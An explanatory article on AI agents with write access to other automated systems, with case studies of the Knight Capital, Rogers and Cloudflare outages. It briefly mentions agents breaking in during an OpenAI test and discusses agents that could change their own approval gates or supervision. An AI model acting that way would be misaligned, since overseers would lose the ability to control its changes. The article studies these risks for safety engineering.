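# AI agents with write access to other automated systems

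## What it means for an AI agent to change another automated system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with limited human involvement. Some agents have write access to other automated systems, which means they have permission to change a system's settings, rules, code, data or model, not just read them. A bank's fraud filter, a telephone company's routers and the software that publishes new versions of a website all follow instructions that somebody wrote earlier. An agent with write access can change those instructions, and the system then follows the new ones, often many thousands of times a day.

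Engineers changed automated systems long before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence on how such changes fail comes from that history. The subject here is access that an organisation deliberately granted to an agent. Break-ins by agents, such as the one OpenAI (2026) disclosed after a test of its own models, are a separate computer security issue.

### First-order actions and second-order changes

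Suppose a shop lets an agent handle complaints. If the agent refunds one customer, it takes a first-order action, which is an act with a direct effect. If it edits the rule for all refunds, it makes a second-order change, which is a change to what another automated system will do later. The shop would keep paying refunds under the new rule even if the agent were permanently shut down.

A second-order change may target a setting, a rule, a program or a model. A setting is a value that a system looks up while it runs, such as the number of seconds a website waits for its database before giving up. A rule sets the action a system takes when a condition is met, such as holding every payment above $1,000 from an account less than a week old. A program is code, such as the routine that picks which of a hundred servers gets the next request. A machine-learning model is harder to edit by hand, so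 an agent usually retrains it, which changes its answers to the same questions.

Agents already work on settings, rules, programs and models. One tool listed in Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) lets an agent manage permission settings in Google's office software. A product page from the payments company Stripe, *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout*, advertises an assistant that helps merchants write rules for allowing, blocking or reviewing payments. The security company Sublime Security has an agent, ADÉ, that writes rules for spotting dangerous email. According to *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), ADÉ searches the company's existing rules for gaps, drafts new ones, and tests them on the malicious message that prompted the work and on old mail. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) surveys agents that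 watch for failed software builds, write a repair and submit it to a human reviewer. Meta (2026) has built a Ranking Engineer Agent, which runs experiments to improve the models that rank advertisements on its platforms.

Usage figures don't show how often agents change other automated systems. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them into those that read, those that reason and those that act on something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the acting tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, as estimated from downloads. But sending one email and changing who may open a company's files both count as acting, so the figure shows that agents are gaining write access in general but doesn't measure how much of that access extends to the instructions of other systems.

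The two orders describe how an effect comes about, not how large it is. Deleting a customer database is a first-order action that may ruin the company, while changing the colour of a button for every future visitor is a second-order change that hardly matters.

### Control plane and data plane

Engineers have older terms for nearly the same division. The control plane is the part of a computer system that sets how the rest behaves, and the data plane is the rest, which does the work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, traces the terms to network routers. A router's data plane moves packets of data according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. In a cloud service, the control plane launches a new virtual server, and the running server is part of the data plane.

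AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simple and separate from its control planes, which have more components and so are more likely to fail. This separation lets running servers keep running when a control plane fails, but it gives less protection when a control plane works as designed and distributes a bad instruction.

Barnes and colleagues apply the two terms to AI agents in software release, where an automated pipeline tests each new version of a program and puts it into use. An agent with data-plane authority may write a patch or rerun a test. Control-plane authority covers the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies and the gates at which a person must approve. In May 2026 they reported that none of the systems they had examined let an agent change approval gates, deployment policies or rollback thresholds without human approval. The finding rests partly on vendors' public documentation,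 which they concede may be incomplete or biased by marketing, and it describes products as sold, which may differ from what a given customer enables. They also worry about drift, in which a company lets an agent write patches, then edit workflow files, then adjust a threshold, and each extension looks reasonable compared with the last.

Whether an agent's change belongs to the data plane or the control plane depends on the system in question. A patch is data-plane work for the pipeline, which stays as it was. For the program that receives the patch, it is a second-order change, because the program will behave differently from then on.

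### Making a decision and changing how it is made

In *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), Cheng Tan, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, divides a system more finely than the two planes do, treating it as a collection of decision points. Each decision point has a set of options, some information available at the moment of choice, and a standard for judging the result. The decider is whatever makes the choice, whether a person, a fixed rule, a neural network or an AI agent.

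One decision dominates another when its outcome determines the options, the information or the standard that the other has to work with. A storage design limits which algorithms can run on it, the algorithm determines which parameters exist, and a parameter's value determines what the running system may do. Tan sorts decisions by this relation and by when each becomes final, which gives four levels inside the system and a fifth, its purpose, above them. Tan's examples come mostly from caches and databases, so the third column below applies the levels to a system that screens payments for fraud. The ratings are from Tan, who does not rate purpose.

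| Level | What the decision settles | In a fraud system | How often | Stakes of one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, purpose | What the system is for and what counts as correct | Stop fraud without turning away honest customers | No rating | No rating |
| L1, design | Main components, how they connect, the objective, the limits they must respect | Score each payment, then apply a cut-off | Rare | Extreme |
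| L2, implementation | The program that does a given job within the design | The code that computes the score | Low | High |
| L3, policy | The values that the program works with | Block every payment that scores above 900 | Medium | Medium |
| L4, runtime | One application of the policy | Block this payment | Extreme | Tiny |

Tan's main distinction, which applies across the levels, is between occupancy, which concerns who or what makes a decision, and revision authority, which is the power to change how the decision is made. A neural network that scores payments occupies a place at L4 because it judges every payment that arrives, but it has no revision authority because it cannot retrain itself or move the cut-off. An agent that adjusts the cut-off once a week has revision authority without occupancy, since it never judges a payment but sets the cut-off applied to all of them.

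Tan then grades systems by the highest level that an AI may revise without a person. A self-tuning system changes its own policy values. A self-rewriting system replaces its own programs, which Tan accepts only if each new version passes verification and a tested non-AI version is ready to take over. A self-architecting system would revise its own design, which Tan treats as an aspiration. Authority at one level includes the levels below it, because whoever installs a new program also chooses its first settings. An agent that rewrites code when an engineer asks has weaker authority than one that decides for itself when a rewrite is due. By Tan's definition of a properly built system, people decide its purpose at every grade, but nothing in the technology enforces this.

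Two kinds of decision relevant to agents fall outside the ladder. One is who decides what, as in a company policy under which the agent tunes and humans approve. The other is what test a revision must pass before it goes live. An agent that could edit either could change how it is supervised, which is roughly what Barnes and colleagues mean by authority over approval gates.

Whether a change belongs to L2 or L3 can depend on where a value is stored. Tan points out that a threshold belongs to L3 if it is in a configuration file, but to L2 if it is written into the program's code. L3 also includes timeouts, retry counts and a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Changes with the same effect can therefore sit at different levels, and they can also get different amounts of scrutiny if a company reviews code strictly and settings loosely. People exploited this gap in review well before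 agents did. Google's *Introduction* to its 2016 book on running large services describes how, when operations staff imposed reviews on product launches, developers responded with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", meaning changes to settings that switch features on.

### Why rarer decisions carry higher stakes

In Tan's table, the stakes of a single decision rise as its frequency falls. A runtime decision, such as blocking a payment, applies only once. A policy decision determines every runtime decision that follows until someone revises the policy, so its consequences are the sum of theirs. A new program determines which policies anyone can set, and a new design determines which programs can exist. Tan gives the ratings in words and does not measure them, and there are exceptions, such as a single approved payment of ten million dollars. The argument still holds as a general tendency,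 because it needs only that a choice at a higher level is applied many times at lower levels.

Running time also favors using AI at the upper levels. A cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data, has nanoseconds to decide what to discard, and even a small neural network may take longer to run than the operation it is meant to improve. Decisions at L2 and L3 are rare enough to allow for a large, slow model, which can write ordinary fast code for the levels below. Tan presents this as the reason agents succeed where earlier machine learning in computer systems stayed narrow. Given the ratings, it also means that agents are most practical at the levels where a single mistake has greater consequences.

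In a hypothetical example, an agent at a shop wrongly pays a $200 refund, and the shop loses $200 once. Another agent has write access to a system that screens 50,000 payments a day. It loosens a fraud rule, and the system then approves an additional 200 fraudulent payments a day, or 0.4% of all payments. At an average loss of $80 each, the change costs the company $16,000 a day. If the company notices after 14 days, it has lost $224,000, which equals 1,120 of the shop's wrong refunds.

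In general form:

**harm = decisions per day × added error rate × cost per error × days to detection**

Here that is 50,000 × 0.004 × $80 × 14. No single factor looks alarming, since each bad payment costs less than the mistaken refund and 996 of every 1,000 payments come out as they would have before. The company can control the number of decisions and the days to detection, but it may not be able to control the agent's error rate. If it had applied the loosened rule to 5% of payments at first, the loss would have been $800 a day. If it had noticed the problem after one day, the total loss would have been $16,000. The formula is a crude measure of what engineers call blast radius, which is how much harm one faulty change can do before someone stops it.

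This estimate is crude because it assumes that conditions stay constant. Criminals who find a gap tell others, so the error rate may climb during the fortnight. Losses also continue after detection until someone repairs the rule. But a looser rule turns away fewer honest customers, and a fair account of the change would subtract that gain from the losses.

In the nearest real counterpart, *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote rules to adjust a payment-fraud detector at eBay. The models read a summary of the detector's decision trees and of how much weight it gave each piece of information, then proposed readable rules for fraud it was likely to miss. A statistical screen kept only the rules that real data supported. These rules raise or lower the detector's score without changing the detector itself, and switching them off restores the original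 score exactly. On an experimental detector, they raised the share of fraud caught by 2.26 percentage points with no loss of precision (the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud). In a replay on an older production detector, rules fitted to one month of data improved precision by an average of 5.64 points over the next seven months while catching the same share of fraud. All of this took place offline, and eBay has not deployed the rules.

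The same experiments show how hard it is to predict the added error rate. Qu and colleagues used three language models and averaged their proposals. On the experimental detector, the best model alone would have raised the catch rate by 3.88 points and the worst would have lowered it by 0.28, but the ranking did not carry over to a public benchmark. Retraining the detector on recent data did far worse, though it is a routine change and an engineer reviewing the proposal would have seen little to object to. Even a light, carefully tuned update lowered the catch rate by 7.69 points, and full retraining left the detector below its former precision at every cut-off tested. The training data covered only payments that earlier filters had approved, so more training reinforced that selection bias.

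### The ordinary path of a reviewed change

Operators of large computer systems have long distrusted changes. A chapter in Google's 2016 book attributed roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The figure is dated, and the chapter doesn't explain how it was calculated, but Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives a similar total. In a sample of thousands of Google's incident reports from 2010 to 2017, new versions of programs triggered 37% of outages and new configurations 31%, against 2% for hardware. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors were the leading cause in the failure reports of Microsoft's and Google's clouds. None of these figures measures how likely any one change is to fail, because a company that makes many changes can trace most of its outages to them even if nearly all of them are harmless.

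A change to an important system follows a set path. A person or an agent proposes it, and a tool produces a diff, which compares the old text with the new and marks every altered line. Another person reads the diff and approves or rejects the change. Automated tests run the changed version away from real customers, often before the reviewer reads the diff. A staged rollout then applies the change to a small part of the system and expands it only while health measurements stay normal. Monitoring continues throughout, and if the measurements become abnormal, a rollback returns the system to its state before the change.

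*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the later stages at Meta, where every code and configuration change must pass through them. Many changes first run on a rehearsal copy of the system that receives duplicated traffic. They then reach a few machines or a small region, wait there for a set period, and spread in phases. Between phases, an automatic checker compares machines that have the change with similar machines that do not. Traffic rises and falls by the hour, so a fixed limit would flag a busy evening as a fault. If a check fails, most pipelines roll back the change automatically, and some pause and call an engineer.

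The checks need as much care as the changes themselves. Engineers learn to ignore a check that raises false alarms, and even a correctly tuned check goes out of date as the service around it changes. In a year of work on these problems, Meta cut the rate of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues also found that most teams never changed their service's default check. The defaults cover generic signs of trouble: processor and memory use, crashes, and error rates.

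The loosened fraud rule from the invented example would pass all of those. Its diff might only change 900 to 940, with a sensible reason attached, and Barnes and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust an agent's work more than it deserves. The tests would confirm that the system blocks payments above 940, as instructed. No machine would crash or slow down during the rollout, because the software treats a fraudulent payment that goes through as a successful payment. Only a check on fraud itself could catch the fault, and fraud often comes to light when a customer complains, days or weeks after a rollout that took hours. A rollback would then restore the old threshold within minutes, but it would not recover the lost money.

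## Two approved changes that failed: Knight Capital in 2012 and Rogers in 2022

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty update to the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. Ten years later the Canadian phone and internet company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers by deleting a filter from its routers. Both were second-order changes that people planned and made without AI agents, and official investigations documented in detail what went wrong.

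### A reused flag and a missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the system that failed, an automated router called SMARS. SMARS received a "parent" order, say to buy 10,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to wherever the shares were available.

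The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new scheme for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. To activate the code, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left its code on the servers. Knight planned to delete Power Peg and install the new code in the same update, so that a "yes" would start the new function.

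Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even when the parent was filled, but this did no harm while it was switched off.

Starting on July 27, Knight copied the new code to a few of SMARS's eight servers at a time. A technician missed one server, which kept the old code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody did. The rollout was staged, but the exchange's scheme had not opened yet, so there were no eligible orders to test the new function. Several days without problems on the first servers were therefore no evidence of how it would behave.

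### The 45 minutes

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, as SMARS processed eligible orders for early trading. Another Knight system began sending automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened, or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

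At 9:30 seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid sequence after the customer's order had been filled. A different part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were filled, but that information did not reach SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

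Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so slow detection doesn't explain the loss. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account that held them also received trades from other sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept trading while engineers looked for the fault.

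One attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly, which returned them to the previous version that still contained Power Peg. Customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set, so the fault that had affected one server now affected all eight.

| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
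| Old | Normal handling | Power Peg keeps sending child orders |
| New | Normal handling | The new function handles the order correctly |

The old code had been harmless for years because nothing activated Power Peg. Uninstalling the update restored July's code, but incoming orders now carried the flag that activated Power Peg. To stop the losses, Knight would have had to block the flagged orders or disconnect SMARS. The SEC does not explain why staff chose to uninstall, but the choice is easy to understand because the trouble began on the new code's first day of use, and undoing the latest change is a normal first response to an outage.

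### The Market Access Rule

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed the firm's preset credit and capital limits. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but did little to check the orders it sent out. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, though such a comparison would have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight capped the prices at which SMARS could trade, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

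Knight also had a limit that might have stopped the trading, a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unexplained positions collected. Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount, but Knight had not connected the ceiling to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool depended on a person watching a screen. The tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and its figures were inaccurate that morning.

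Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The filter that Rogers deleted

Rogers had far more process around its change than Knight did. In its first filing to Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, Rogers (2022) listed budget and project approvals, a design document, a written method of procedure, a risk assessment and testing. The change was a seven-phase upgrade of the core network, the central routers that carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. Rogers began the upgrade on February 8, and the first five phases went without incident. The sixth began at 2:27 a.m. on July 8, when traffic was low.

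Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for the CRTC, explains how that phase brought the network down. Routers exchange lists of the destinations they can reach, and each entry is called a route. Rogers's distribution routers, which link customers' connections to the core, held routes for the whole internet, but the core needed only a small share of them. A filter on the distribution routers limited the number sent to the core to about 10,000. Without the filter, a single distribution router sent more than 900,000.

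At 4:43 a.m. Rogers deleted the filter from the first distribution router. The router's standard configuration allowed it to copy internet routes into the protocol that Rogers's own routers used among themselves, and the filter had been blocking those routes. Core equipment began to fail within two minutes. By 4:58 the volume of routes had exceeded the memory of the core routers, which then stopped processing traffic.

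In a second filing, Rogers (2022) confirmed that removing the filter was part of the approved procedure, so the engineer had followed the plan. Why the procedure included this step is less clear. According to Xona Partners, staff were trying to clean up the routers' configuration files. Rogers told the regulator that the removal was meant to prevent a service problem, and withheld the details as confidential.

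Rogers attributed the failure largely to a difference between its two makes of router. One make limits the routes that distribution routers send, while the other relies on controls in the core routers that receive them. Xona Partners disagreed that the two makes were incompatible, since many operators combine them and their differences are well documented. Rogers could have limited how many routes its core routers accepted, but had not done so. With that limit, the same deletion might not have brought down the core.

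The outage lasted about 26 hours, from 4:58 a.m. on July 8 until 7:00 a.m. the next day, with service returning gradually from the first afternoon. According to Xona Partners, it affected more than 12 million customers. Rogers's updated count, reported by IT World Canada, was 10.242 million wireless and 2.92 million wireline customers. Many people could not reach emergency services by phone, and four emergency alerts in Saskatchewan never reached mobile phones on Rogers's network. The company credited customers with five days of fees, worth about C$150 million, but told the regulator that it could not estimate the direct economic losses.

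### How five good phases lowered the rating of the sixth

Rogers used an algorithm that scored the risk of each change partly on how earlier changes had gone. It rated the first change in the series High and later ones Medium, and by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to Low. According to Xona Partners, the Low rating meant that staff did not have to give the change extra scrutiny, get higher-level approval or test it in a laboratory. The industry normally treats a change to this kind of filter as high risk and tests it in a laboratory first.

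Past successes are reasonable evidence when the next change resembles them, but five is not many. If every phase had an independent one-in-five chance of causing an outage, five clean phases in a row would still happen about a third of the time. The phases of an upgrade also differ, so success with one kind of edit is weak evidence about another. Xona Partners found that the Low rating did not reflect the particular danger of changing routing policy at the edge of the core.

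The score also combined the likelihood of a failure with the damage it would cause. A run of successes may lower the estimated chance of failure, but it does not reduce the damage if a failure happens. The sixth phase involved routers that could disable every service Rogers sold, and this was as true in July as in February. A rating based on what a change could break would have stayed High however well the earlier phases had gone.

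An agent that makes many small changes a day could build a long record of success within a week, and under a scoring rule like the one at Rogers, it would soon face much less review.

In its July filing, Rogers wrote that it had "validated all aspects of this change", but Xona Partners listed ineffective auditing of new configurations and limited laboratory testing among the deficiencies behind the outage. Both accounts may be sincere, because a company can complete every step its process requires after an algorithm has reduced the number of steps. Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. The new version would have rated the same change High and sent it for stricter audit and approval, though Xona Partners cautioned that the method is complex and that how well it works would become clear only in use.

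### Repairing a network without a network

Rogers's engineers normally controlled the routers through a management network that ran over the core. When the core failed, they lost the connection they needed to repair it. The person making the change was cut off at 4:43 a.m. and could not update the ticket. Amazon's cloud business separates its control and data planes to guard against a failure of the control plane, whereas Rogers's means of control depended on the network that carried its traffic.

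Staff also relied on Rogers for their own phone and internet service. They took just over two hours to reach the network operations centre, which had no backup link from another provider. Almost five hours passed before Rogers sent other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites, and technicians had to travel to the affected routers to work on them.

Even then, the response team did not know which change to undo. Rogers had made several that night, and the team suspected two of them. At first the team could not read the error logs from the failed routers. It concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the flood was coming from the distribution routers. The team took about 14 hours to find the cause.

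Some routers can automatically undo a change if the engineer loses contact before confirming it. Rogers had not turned this feature on, though Xona Partners could not say whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. Bell and Telus, the other large Canadian carriers, offered help, but moving customers to their networks would have required access to Rogers's subscriber databases, which the outage had also made inaccessible. Rogers added that no competitor could have absorbed more than 10 million extra mobile customers at once. Rogers's radio network was still running, so many phones did not switch to another carrier to make emergency calls.

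Rogers later built a separate management network, arranged backup links from other providers and set overload limits on its routers. The regulator, the CRTC, accepted Xona Partners' finding that these measures had addressed the cause of the outage (*Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, 2024).

### What the reviewers saw

Nobody at Knight reviewed the installation on the eight servers, although staff repeatedly reviewed the firm's system of controls. In 2011, people from compliance, business and technology assessed whether Knight met the Market Access Rule and concluded that it did. According to the SEC, they mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. This could not reveal controls that Knight had never built, and they did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In later periodic reviews, staff did not consider unused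 code or how Knight installed new code.

That October, Knight had a warning. After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, one of its trading desks went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certification, believing that the firm's controls complied with the rule. Because of a drafting error, the document stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

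Carefully reviewing the new code would probably not have prevented the accident either, because the code worked on every server that had it. A diff would have shown the flag's new use, but not that a server had missed the update or that an edit seven years earlier had broken the counting step. The SEC argued that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counting step.

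Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by an engineer who works on large websites, objects to drawing such lessons from the order. The SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. A list of things people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, and the omissions look obvious mainly because the reader knows the outcome. The author asks whether anyone would judge Knight's precautions so harshly if the same mistake had cost $1,000. The objection weakens any confident claim about the people involved, though not the account of how the flag and the eighth server produced the trades. The SEC did not report what else the engineers were dealing with that week, or how many harmless automatic emails they usually received.

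At Rogers, the approved procedure included the deletion. Five earlier phases of the change had succeeded, and it was rated Low. The edit only removed configuration. Its effect depended on how the distribution routers behaved by default without the filter and on a missing limit on different routers made by another company, neither of which the deleted lines would have shown. A laboratory test on a realistic copy of the network could have revealed both, but the Low rating had made that test optional.

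The CRTC asked Rogers what it had expected to happen when it removed the filter, and how the routers behaved by default. Rogers answered both questions in confidence, so the public record does not show whether its reviewers misjudged how the routers would behave or never considered it. Xona Partners noted that Rogers had written a comprehensive analysis of the causes of its April 2021 outage but had not provided one for the July 2022 outage.

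## Cloudflare's three outages and its repair of configuration changes, 2025 to 2026

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It delivers pages from data centres in hundreds of cities and filters out attacks and unwanted automated traffic. Between November 2025 and February 2026 it had three outages, each of which began with a change its own staff made to improve security or reliability. Cloudflare does not mention AI agents among the causes in its accounts of the outages. But in two of them, an automated process was changing the network's configuration without a person approving each change, as an AI agent with write access would. Cloudflare has since rebuilt its controls and handed part of the reviewing to AI.

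### November 18, 2025: a file that outgrew its limit

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. A configuration file lists the traits of a request, called features, that the model uses, of which there are about 60. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), wrote that the company generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network so that the model could keep up with attackers' changing tactics. Each new file was a second-order change that a program made by itself.

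The failure started in the database that supplied the file's contents. At 11:05 (all times here are UTC), engineers deployed a change to its permissions. Until then, queries that drew on several machines had run through a shared system account. Cloudflare wanted them to run under the account of whoever had sent them, so that it could set finer limits and stop one user's bad query from affecting others. As a step towards this, the change let users see descriptions of the tables in a second database, r0, which they could already reach indirectly.

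The program that built the feature file queried the names and types of all the columns in one table. The query specified the table's name but not the database's, which had worked because users could see only one database. After the change, the query also matched the underlying tables in r0 and returned duplicate rows, which the program added to the file as extra features. Prince describes the new file both as double the old size and as having more than 200 features. Doubling 60 features would give only 120, and Prince does not explain the difference in the post.

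The bot software reserved memory for features in advance, so it limited them to 200, which seemed ample with about 60 in use. When the oversized file arrived, a check correctly returned an error, but the surrounding code had been written as if the check would always succeed, and the program crashed. Visitors to customers' sites saw an error page. Unlike Rogers, Cloudflare had a limit, but its software could not safely handle a file that exceeded it.

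A reviewer would have struggled to predict this. The query's text had not changed, so no diff would have shown it. A reviewer reading the permission change would have had to know that a program elsewhere depended on seeing only one database.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, and only the new version crashed. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers on it who used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors. A monitor that counted only server errors would have missed these blocked visits.

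### Why staff suspected an attack

The errors began at about 11:20, then stopped and started again. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database one part at a time. If the query ran on a part that already had the change, it produced a bad file; otherwise it produced a good one. The network received a new file every five minutes and failed or recovered depending on whether the file was bad or good. Once every part of the database had the change, every file was bad. Hicks (2025), using outside measurements in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*, attributed the fluctuation to machines loading the file at different times. Prince's explanation is better supported because Cloudflare could inspect the files and the database.

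Cloudflare staged the permission change, but this gave its customers little protection because the first part of the database to receive the change could already send a bad file to the whole network. A staged rollout limits damage only if the effects stay within the part that has changed. Staging this change also made the fault harder to recognise.

Faults inside Cloudflare's network do not usually fix themselves for a few minutes and then return. Staff knew of a recent series of very large attacks that flooded networks with traffic, and they worried that this was another. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts entirely outside its own network, then went down by coincidence, and some of the team thought that someone was attacking both. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on an engineer's blog about failures in complex systems, argues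 that experienced staff diagnose faults largely by recognising patterns. This usually works well, but it can mislead them when a new fault resembles a recent one.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of its start. Staff first focused on errors in a storage service, which the crash had caused, and were not confident that the bot file was the trigger until 13:37. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, then distributed an old one and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06.

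The outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to Hicks. Some of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Others routed their visitors around Cloudflare, which restored their sites but removed Cloudflare's protection. Security experts told Krebs on Security (2025) that this may have exposed those sites to traffic that Cloudflare normally blocks.

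### December 5, 2025: switching off a test tool

The next outage began with an urgent security fix. A critical vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites, had become public that week. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's body in memory while checking it for attacks. Engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte to protect more customers who used React. According to Cloudflare (2025), they released this change gradually.

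During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which sent changes to every server within seconds instead of in stages.

Staff turned the tool off with a kill switch, which exists to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. They followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The old version of the proxy correctly skipped the rule, but a bug that had been in the code for years then made it fail when it tried to read the results of the rules it had not run.

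The failure affected customers who were on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic (ordinary web requests). The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found nearly the same times using outside measurements. Recovery was much faster than in November because staff soon identified the change responsible and only had to revert it.

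The new proxy handled the kill switch without trouble, although it had crashed in November. Of the two changes that morning, turning off an unused tool looked harmless. The larger memory allowance looked riskier because it affected customers' requests directly, and Cloudflare rolled it out gradually.

After the November outage, Cloudflare had begun work to limit the effect of single updates, but had not finished it. It believed that the work would have helped had it been complete.

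### Why settings spread faster than code

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a repair programme that took priority over the company's other work. It traced both outages to a difference between how Cloudflare released software and how it changed configuration. New software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration changes skipped these steps, and the system that distributed them could reach 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Meta, by contrast, rolls out both code and configuration in stages.

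Cloudflare deployed configuration changes quickly because customers expect a new security rule to take effect at once, and a firewall that takes hours to respond to a new attack is much less useful. But the company concluded that changes to its network were rarely so urgent.

Cloudflare planned to extend its method for releasing software, called health-mediated deployment, to configuration. The team that owns a service decides in advance which measurements show that a release is working, how quickly the release should spread and what to do if it fails. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) gives the example of a service that must keep server errors below 0.1% of requests. If the success rate falls unexpectedly where the new code is running, the system automatically rolls the code back. Cloudflare also replays data from past incidents to see how quickly these checks would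 have reacted.

Code Orange was due to cover all live systems by the end of March 2026. In the meantime, Cloudflare had a smaller incident on January 22, when an error in an automated routing configuration caused its Miami data centre to leak routes to other networks.

### February 20, 2026: a clean-up task deletes live addresses

The third outage came from the safety programme itself. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks in blocks called prefixes. Traffic cannot reach a prefix that no network announces. Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes, which staff had been doing by hand. Code Orange was meant to replace such risky manual work, so engineers wrote a task to regularly find and delete the prefixes awaiting removal.

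*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) includes the faulty line of code. The task's request included the parameter "pending_delete" but gave it no value. The server applied the filter only if the parameter had a value, so it returned every customer prefix. The task treated all of them as prefixes to delete and began deleting them, along with their attached settings.

In the February outage, the programmer had included a filter in the query, but the two programs differed in how the filter should be written. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, at first took this for the familiar mistake of forgetting to filter a query. November's query did lack a filter. In both cases, a program received far more rows than its programmers expected and continued without checking the number.

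Cloudflare had tested the code in a test environment whose data resembled the live data as closely as possible, but the simulated data was not good enough to expose the fault. Reviewers and testers had concentrated on the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, and those worked. They had not tested what would happen if the task changed customers' data without an explicit request. This gap matters for agents too, because a test of what a person would do through an interface may not cover what a program does unprompted.

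The release finished at 17:46, and the task first ran at 17:56. As with Knight's staged installation, health checks during the release could not have detected a fault in the task, because it had not yet run. At 18:13 Cloudflare began responding to errors on the website of 1.1.1.1, its public address-lookup service. An engineer stopped the task at 18:46.

In those 50 minutes, the task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes. Cloudflare's addressing system passed each change to the network immediately, and the staged rollout that would have slowed the changes was still being built. No automatic check stopped the task, but it worked through the prefixes progressively, which gave people time to intervene. Tuber and Trumic credit this gradual pace with sparing the other customers. At the same average rate, the task would have needed almost two and a half more hours to withdraw the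 remaining prefixes.

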